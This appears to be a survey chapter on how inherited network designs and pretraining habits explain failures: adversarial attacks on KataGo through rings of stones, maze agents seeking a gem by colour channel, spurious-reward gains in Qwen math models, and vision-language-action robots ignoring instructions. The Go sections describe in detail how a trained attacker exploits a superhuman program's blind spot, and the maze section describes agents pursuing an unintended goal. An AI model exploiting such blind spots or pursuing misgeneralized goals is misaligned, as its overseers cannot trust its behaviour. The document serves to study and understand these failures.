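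The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves, which turned a rare task into a common one. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Familiarity with Python probably explains only part of the drop. A Python program can track memory positions by name, while anyone writing Brainfuck directly has to remember where everything is, which is hard for people too.

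## Game-playing agents: were networks designed for images to blame?

Developers of programs that play the board game Go adopted networks from image recognition. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top player Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, used convolutional networks, the usual type for photographs at the time. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, describes the program as a combination of "fairly standard pieces". Researchers later found that the strongest Go programs badly misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones, and the networks' preference for local patterns was an obvious possible cause.

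### Why a Go board suits an image network

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, which a network can read as a small image. Many useful patterns cover only a few points and mean much the same wherever they occur, so filters that slide across the board are a natural choice.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained several small networks in the same way to play Go on a smaller 9 by 9 board. They tested each one against four versions of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. An all-convolutional network won 54.6% of its games, while one built entirely from self-attention won 39.9%, so the preference for local patterns is an advantage in ordinary play.

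It could be a disadvantage when a program has to judge whether a group of stones is safe. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the grid lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and this can depend on stones a long way off. In a ladder, for example, one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and a single stone near the far edge can decide whether it escapes.

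A typical convolutional filter combines each point with its eight neighbours, so information moves one point per layer and takes 18 layers to cross the board from corner to corner. KataGo's networks are deep enough for this, and they also use global pooling, which gives each point a summary of the whole board. The networks can therefore take distant stones into account, but training may still not produce a rule that uses them correctly.

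### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. The number of search steps per move, called visits, largely determines how well it plays. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers added a simple rule to prevent this and trained a new attacker, which won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it.

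The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so its wins didn't come from playing Go well. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

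One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### The hypothesis of a local rule

Wu suggested that the convolutional network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, suppose each layer passes a running count of liberties from stone to neighbouring stone, adding any it meets. Along a line of stones with three liberties, the count stops at three. If the stones form a closed ring, the count can go round again and reach six, then nine, so a ring about to be captured would look safe. A correct method has to keep track of which liberties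 it has already counted, which is harder to learn, and the simpler method almost always works because large rings in danger of capture are rare in normal games.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the ring itself matters. They compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results link the error to rings, but they don't show that another kind of network would have avoided it.

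Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have used the ring attack to beat several more. These programs all used convolutional networks and learned from their own games, much as KataGo did, so comparing them couldn't show whether the weakness came from the network design or the training method.

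### Replacing the convolutional network

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used a training method similar to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer. They trained the transformer only on its own games, so it could not have picked up a convolutional program's mistakes by learning from that program's games.

The new agent trained more slowly than a convolutional one and was weaker for the same amount of computation. But with 32,768 visits it reached roughly the level of the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at that setting.

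The transformer also misjudged rings. After the researchers adapted the original attacker to the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. This attacker loses to amateurs, so even these few wins suggest that the transformer and KataGo share a weakness. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards of 11 by 11 points, where distances are much shorter.

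Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve it. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, so convolution is not its only source. Convolution could still make a difference, but comparing the 78% and 97.3% results can't settle this because the attackers and amounts of search differed.

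### Self-play, rare positions and a hybrid network

Of the remaining explanations, the researchers mainly suspect self-play. A program that plays only equally strong copies of itself may have little incentive to explore unusual positions, and it can learn a way of judging groups that works in all the games it plays. They also leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning generally.

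If rings were a problem only because they are rare in self-play, adding them to the training games should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that built slightly different rings, and one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits.

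They also trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in alternating turns for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Human players see little difference between these rings and can defend against all of them. KataGo learned about particular rings from the extra examples but did not learn a general rule, so scarcity of examples is at most part of the explanation. A much larger and more varied set might still work, and the researchers also suggest training against a population of different opponents.

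Ju and colleagues' hybrid network provides evidence about both possible causes. It had ten blocks, with three self-attention blocks placed among the convolutional ones. The researchers compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks on the full-size board. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of using self-play. Each network then played 720 games against the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring.

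The attacker beat the all-convolutional network in 70.4% of these games and the hybrid in 23.9%. The hybrid was also better at judging which player would own the stones in a ring, with a mean squared error of 1.07 against 2.58. To test the networks on ladders, the researchers froze each one and trained a small added layer to predict whether the chased group would escape. The layer was right 80.0% of the time with the hybrid and 59.2% with the all-convolutional network. Both networks had learned from the same games, so the difference in design apparently mattered here.

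However, the attacker had not adapted to the hybrid. The pure transformer also lost only occasionally to the original attacker but lost most of its games to an adapted one, so a determined opponent may be able to beat the hybrid more than 23.9% of the time. The hybrid was the stronger player overall, too, winning 60.9% of its games against versions of KataGo, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

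Self-play can't be the only source of the weakness either, because the all-convolutional network had never played against itself, yet it lost most of the games that began with a ring. Endangered large rings hardly ever occur in human games or in self-play. The most plausible account is that both kinds of training don't provide enough evidence to determine the correct rule, and that a network with more long-range connections is somewhat more likely to find it. No one has tested this by training the same set of networks on both kinds of game and then adapting an attacker to each.

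KataGo has since adopted transformers. In 2026 AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, switched to KataGo's new transformer network and reported stronger analysis with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But the older networks also played well on average, so this doesn't show whether the new one evaluates rings correctly.

### Maze agents that seemed to prefer colour

A second suspicion about image networks comes from the paper that reported the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, using only the pixels on the screen. They then replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went to the gem, which was goal misgeneralization if the designer had wanted them to seek lines. The agents may have preferred colour to shape, much as image classifiers often prefer texture. A network receives colour directly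 in its input but has to learn to recognize shapes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a less general explanation. They first noticed that the original test was uneven, because shrinking the image to the agent's input size hid the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, where both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

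The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which also determined the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line over the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because a green line doesn't match the yellow goal any better than a red one.

The explanation is that computers store each pixel's colour as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a combination of red and green.

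| Object | Red value | Green value | Blue value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

In training, an agent could find the yellow line equally well through its red values or its green ones. Against a black background, an agent that relies on green can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the same agent can detect both objects. An agent that relies on red can detect the red line but not the green one.

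To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. Preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in how often they chose the gem.

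The black backgrounds also made the results for red and green lines much more alike. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures in the original mazes, which were unevenly spread over the three colour values, made one value more useful to most agents. If so, the agents in the original experiment agreed across seeds because of the textures, not because of a preference built into the network.

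Shape may explain some of the remaining 44% of the variation. The green line and the yellow gem have the same green value, so an agent that relies on green and consistently chooses the line must also be using something else to tell them apart, perhaps shape or size. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which looks more like a preference for lines. Of 512 other agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still moved through the maze efficiently.

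The researchers caution that their maze may be too simple for an agent to learn anything general about shape, and that agents in richer settings may really prefer colour. They also used one type of network throughout, so they didn't test whether a different design would behave differently. The red, green and blue format was itself inherited from displays and cameras. It determined which shortcuts were available but not which one an agent took, since agents with the same network and format chose differently when only the seed changed.

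## Reinforcement learning on language models: gains that come from pretraining habits

Unlike the Go and maze agents, which started reinforcement learning with random weights, a language model has already learned habits of answering from pretraining, and the reward acts on those habits. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program to check each final answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In 2025, researchers found that this method could greatly improve some models even when the rewards were random.

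### What a checked answer reinforces

The model writes several answers to each problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training rule, then scores each answer against the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. Every token in an answer gets the same score, whichever step made the answer right, so training also reinforces the answer's style and layout.

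If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model doesn't change. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several algorithms that might help here on a graph-search task. None of them worked, but adding easier problems did. As with a KL penalty, training can't reinforce an answer the base model never gives, so the base model's habits largely determine which solutions reinforcement learning can find.

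### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Answers that earned a point | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the true answer | 29.1 |
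| Majority vote | Those that matched the original model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with a final answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. They also improved the model when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds. When no answer ever earned a reward, the model stayed the same.

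Other model families mostly did not benefit. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models often stayed level or got worse with random or incorrect ones. Even Qwen gained little from the four other rewards on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after its training data ended. They changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

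### Code that the model cannot run

Before reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%.

To test whether the model had used code on easier problems, Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and from 41.6% to 22.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

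Habits besides writing code were also useful. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that training may also have reduced repetition.

OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2-7B fine-tuned on example answers, wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but only 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code. Training with the format reward alone lowered its accuracy, but when a ban on Python was added, accuracy rose by 8.9 points instead. The base model never wrote code on these problems, so the habit came from supervised fine-tuning, not from pretraining.

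### How clipping could amplify a habit

Random rewards should have no average effect, because they are as likely to penalize a habit as to reinforce it. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues made clipping their main explanation for why they do. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. The training rule divides each token's new probability by its old one. With the usual limit of 0.2, a positive score stops raising the token once this ratio passes 1.2, and a negative score stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. Scores in the opposite direction still act, so random scores have three effects:

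- Above 1.2, only negative scores act, and they push the token down.
- Between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative scores cancel out on average.
- Below 0.8, only positive scores act, and they push the token up.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why clipping favours likely tokens. If a token's old probability is 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach. Clipping therefore never pushes the token down, but it does push it up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.5 has no such advantage because it can cross both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6. Over many steps, the model should do more of what it already does most of the time.

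When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same drift towards initially likely choices when they used GRPO on a simple choice problem with no language model. REINFORCE, an older rule without clipping, did not produce this drift.

Chen, Li and colleagues got the opposite result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. But the rest of the update averages out under random rewards, while the effect of clipping can build up, so this comparison is not decisive. Their runs without clipping are stronger evidence, since they show that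 a model can improve without it. Both teams used few runs, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

### Were the test problems in the training data?

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had seen MATH-500 during pretraining and that random rewards helped it recall the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any.

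A model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it has never seen. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tested seven models on 60 recent competition problems to see how often this happens. No model completed any problem exactly when given the first 60%, which supports Wu and colleagues' result. When given the first 80%, the models completed 8.6%, often because only a stock ending such as "Find m+n" was left.

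For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems at random and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Since Qwen could clearly improve at this arithmetic, the researchers conclude that mathematical strength alone doesn't explain the gains on MATH-500.

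However, the two tests differ in more than leakage. The new problems are bare calculations with long decimal answers, so habits like setting up a problem well help less. The researchers also had to give partial credit for close answers because the model almost never got an answer exactly right.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside the network. As they trained Qwen with incorrect rewards, it gave higher probability to the right answers on MATH-500 but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo gave lower probability to both. The researchers then copied internal activity from the trained Qwen into the original one, layer by layer. Copying a layer up to layer 20 restored many correct answers, but copying one from layer 21 onward restored far fewer. They could raise or lower accuracy on the leaked problems by strengthening or weakening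 particular neurons in this region.

This is good evidence that training changed a specific part of the network, but weaker evidence that the part stores memorized answers. Yan and colleagues classed a problem as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a better method of solving problems would produce the same pattern. They also saw a small gain on LiveMathBench, which they suggest came from better-organized answers. The gain was on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

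### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain came from how the researchers prompted the base model. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, substantially reduced the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original model with ordinary good prompting.

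This is compatible with both clipping and leakage. Training may move the model away from a layout that suits it badly, and its answers may then come from memory, a sound method, or both.

### Same answers and rewards, different base models

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the training became unstable. Leakage could still explain the gain, because they report signs that both the Llama model's base model and the stronger model had been trained on test questions.

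They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of G answers are right, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The formula explains why noise does less damage to a strong model, but not why the model improves.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a swap experiment. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training on higher-quality, more task-focused text. They trained each version on a fixed set of answers with random rewards, and then on a set that the other version had written. The test used newly generated school mathematics problems, so neither version could have memorized the answers. Each row below covers 16 runs.

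| Version that wrote the answers | Version in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-trained version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. The 80.0% is less impressive than it looks because that one run gained 66.5 points, over 90% of the total for all 16 runs in its row. The average of 13.7 points in the last row is more reliable because no single run dominates it.

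Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens, so that no answer could be right. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, random rewards raised a later mid-trained version's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never went above 23%. The instruction apparently prompted a way of working that the model already had, and some of the random updates strengthened that habit.

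These gains show that a model can benefit from random rewards without leaked test problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) assumed the opposite when checking its training data. Random rewards didn't improve its base model on any benchmark, and the paper took this as a sign that the test problems had been removed successfully. But a lack of improvement is also weak evidence that the data is clean, because a model may see a problem a few times without memorizing its answer. Anand found 15-word passages from 52.9% of the longer MATH-500 problems in the training text of OLMo 2, yet random rewards didn't improve OLMo2-7B on that test.

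*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, considers the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The evidence for leakage in Qwen is strong, but it is unclear how much of the 21.4 points came from recall and how much from code, layout or other habits. *Mirage or Method?* reports that the surprising gains depend on the base model already being able to solve the problems within several attempts, a condition that fits most of these results. OLMo2-7B started at just 9.0% on MATH-500.

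### Teaching the habits first

The base model also matters when the rewards are correct. Two of Mao and colleagues' OLMo versions started at 3.5% accuracy, but with correct rewards one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, identified some of the habits that make this difference. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same training on the game, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

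Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers taught Llama these habits directly by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate them. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

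The examples worked equally well when all their final answers were wrong, so Llama had not simply learned correct solutions. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers were not the reason either. During reinforcement learning, the model checked its work and backtracked more often, while the other two habits faded.

Countdown is only one game, and it rewards trial and error more than most mathematics does. But Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits, so the habits can come from general text as well as from examples of the game.

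### Credit for the wrong cause

Qwen models trained with correct rewards beat those trained with random rewards by only 7.7 points on MATH-500, so most of the improvement came from the base model and did not require an informative reward. The error in this case was in how researchers interpreted the scores. When a Qwen model improved after training with a new reward, they credited the reward with teaching it to reason.

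Some methods that worked on Qwen were also less reliable on other models, though researchers had assumed they would carry over. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer and one that trains it on a single solved problem. On Qwen models, both worked about as well as training with correct rewards, but they often failed to improve Llama and OLMo. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random reward as a control.

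## Robots: visual features trained on captions and reused for movement

Robot developers often start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. They turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. The VLM can already recognize far more objects than the robot recordings contain. But it learned to describe pictures, and a description can be correct without specifying exactly where a gripper should close.

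### From a picture to a movement

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a language model, which processes these vectors together with the text. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts such a model into a robot controller with as few additions as possible, to compare VLMs fairly. One new token follows the picture and the instruction (for example, "pick up cube"). A small added network turns this token's final vector into the next few movements of the arm, including whether the gripper should be open or closed. The additions make up less than 1% of the model.

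Training is by imitation. For each moment in a recording, the model predicts what the demonstrator did next, and training reduces

squared error of the movement + cross-entropy of open or closed

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the right option a low probability. (The researchers soften the squared error for large misses.) If the arm should move 5 cm and the model predicts 3 cm, the first term is positive and training corrects it. A VLM that answers "the mug is on the table" gets no such correction.

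Other VLAs differ mainly in the last step. OpenVLA divides each movement into small ranges and outputs them as tokens, like words. π0 passes the VLM's internal vectors to a separate network called an action expert.

### What captions leave out

Many VLMs took their image encoder from CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text. During training, it receives a batch of pictures with their captions, and for each picture it reduces

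−log [exp(s_own) / Σ exp(s_j)]

where s_j is the similarity between the picture's vector and that of caption j, and s_own is the similarity to its own caption. Suppose one photograph shows a mug at the left edge of a table and another shows it at the right edge, and both have the caption "a red mug on a table". The encoder can match both pictures to the caption equally well by giving them the same vector, so this loss doesn't reward it for recording where the mug is. Some information about position may survive anyway, particularly in the vectors for separate patches of the picture, which VLMs commonly use.

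*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong and colleagues, 2024) showed that such gaps affect VLMs, most of which, among open models at the time, used CLIP's encoder unchanged. The researchers looked for "CLIP-blind pairs", pictures that CLIP encoded almost identically but DINOv2, which learned without captions, encoded differently. They inspected each pair, wrote a question about the visible difference, and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both pictures. The questions covered nine kinds of detail, including which way an object faces and where objects are relative to each other. Every VLM they tested, including GPT-4V, did poorly.

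Tong and colleagues traced the errors mainly to the encoder and reduced them by mixing in features from DINOv2. They deliberately chose image pairs that CLIP confused, so the test shows that the blind spots exist but not how often they matter. The test also measured answers rather than movements, so it doesn't show how the blind spots affect a robot's actions.

### Better VLMs did not reliably make better robots

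Zhang, Chen and colleagues converted nine VLMs in the same way and tested them on three simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, a robot arm attempts five tabletop tasks in a row, in a scene with different colours from those in training. The score is the average number it completes. In SimplerEnv, the model learns from recordings of a real robot and then attempts four tasks in simulation. Libero-10 consists of ten longer tasks. The table gives the results for five of the nine models.

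| VLM | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv (% success) | Libero-10 (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.075 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.057 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.142 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.506 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.096 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

A VLM's general ability to answer questions about images predicted its success on Calvin (a correlation of 0.84) but not on SimplerEnv (−0.36) or Libero-10 (−0.19). Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. With only nine models, neither negative correlation is distinguishable from zero, so these figures don't show that better VLMs make worse robots. The researchers also had to estimate three models' general ability from fewer tests. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 attempts, so chance could easily produce a ten-point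 gap between two models.

Extra training on spatial and robotics questions didn't help either. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5VL on seven kinds of tasks, such as pointing at a location, estimating distances and predicting depth, before turning them into VLAs. All seven scored slightly lower on Calvin than the unaltered models. Training on 1.4 million pointing examples improved pointing by about 20%, but the Calvin score fell from 3.856 to 3.783.

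### Freezing the encoder

To find out which part of the VLM was limiting the robots' performance, the researchers froze one part at a time during robot training. They also trained some models from random weights. The table shows the average number of Calvin tasks completed.

| VLM | All parts trained | Image encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
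| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.856 | 2.855 | 3.849 | 1.381 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.057 | 2.823 | 3.874 | 1.769 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.506 | 0.495 | 3.485 | 1.129 |

Freezing the image encoder is a partial version of the fixed-feature transfer that preserved old cues in image classifiers, and here it greatly reduced performance. PaliGemma-1 fell from 3.506 tasks to 0.495, which is worse than the same network did with no pretraining. A shortage of trainable parameters can't explain the losses. With its encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the smaller one had in total, yet it did much worse than the smaller one did when all its parameters were trained. Sharper images didn't make up for a frozen encoder.

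Freezing the word embeddings, the table that gives each token its initial vector, made little difference. The rest of the language model could still change, so language processing may still have needed adjustment.

The encoder might have needed retraining only because simulated images look different from the photographs it had learned from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3VL-4B and BridgeV2, a dataset of real-robot recordings. They first trained the VLM to predict the robot's movements as text tokens, once with the encoder frozen and once with the whole model trainable. They then built VLAs from both versions and from the original VLM, and tested them on SimplerEnv.

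| Extra training on real robot movements | Encoder frozen in the final stage | Encoder trained in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Language model only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Language model and encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

The extra training used only real pictures, so it couldn't have taught the encoder what simulated ones look like. Yet success with a frozen encoder rose from 27.6% to 45.7% after the encoder learned from real movements. The researchers conclude that the main problem is a difference in purpose, because features suited to describing pictures and answering questions lack some of the detail that movement requires.

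This is good evidence against the simulation gap as the main cause, but it comes from only one VLM. The extra training both taught the encoder to predict movements and showed it many more pictures of robot arms over tables, and either change could explain the result. Training a version to answer questions about the same pictures, then freezing its encoder, would help separate their effects.

Developers can't discard the old encoder and start from random weights without a large drop in performance. On SimplerEnv, the three models in the Calvin table scored between 46% and 56% with pretraining, and between 14% and 19% without it. The inherited features were therefore necessary but still unsuited to the job, and the most effective remedy was to keep training them on movements.

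### Losing what was worth keeping

Training every weight has its own cost, because the robot can forget what the VLM knew. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, measured this with a test called GrinningFace. A robot arm has to pick up a cube and place it on one of three printed emojis, named in the instruction. Emojis are common on the internet but hardly ever appear in robot recordings, so a robot that recognizes a new one must be using knowledge from its VLM. The researchers assume that

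overall success = success at the movement × success at recognition

The movement counts as a success if the cube lands on any of the three cards. Recognition is the share of those successes in which the robot chose the right card.

The baseline followed the design of π0 and used PaliGemma, which had identified about 90% of the emojis in a separate check before any robot training. PaliGemma was then trained on 913,000 robot recordings, followed by 500 recordings of the emoji task. A repeat of the comparison used a real arm that only had to touch the right card, with emojis from outside the fine-tuning set.

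| Training method | Touched any card | Touched the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| No robot training before the emoji task | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Movements output as tokens | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Abstract descriptions of movement as an extra target | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Naming emojis alongside robot training | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Choosing at random among three cards would be right about 10 times in 30. The baseline therefore moved perfectly but had lost nearly all its ability to use what it knew about emojis. Skipping the large first stage of robot training preserved much more of that ability. In simulation, however, the model that skipped this stage needed about 20,000 training steps to learn a simple movement that the baseline learned in 2,000 to 5,000.

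Practice at naming emojis during robot training worked best, but only when the pictures showed the emojis printed on cards in the robot's scene. Practice at naming the original symbols didn't help. The card practice covered exactly the knowledge that the test measured, so the 26 correct choices don't show that the robot's other knowledge survived equally well.

These results are consistent with the freezing experiment. Touching a card requires less precision than most Calvin tasks, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the movement simple. The same training can improve the new visual features a robot needs for precise movement while damaging the old ones it needs to recognize unfamiliar things.

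### Robots that ignore their instructions

VLAs also make errors that look like a failure to understand language but probably come from the robot recordings. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO, the family of simulated tasks that includes Libero-10. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still completed 69.1% of the tasks, down from 97.1% with instructions. π0.5, a successor to π0, completed 51.7%, down from 96.9%.

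They could do this because the scene usually revealed the task. In one group of tasks, where the scene stayed the same and only the goal varied, both models succeeded about 10% of the time without instructions and about 98% with them.

The researchers then asked for different tasks in the familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 0.4% and 78.6%. When the researchers removed the object used in the old task, average success on one set of new tasks rose from 20% to 40%.

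Fang and colleagues describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(action | scene, instruction) ∝ P(action | scene) × P(instruction | action, scene)

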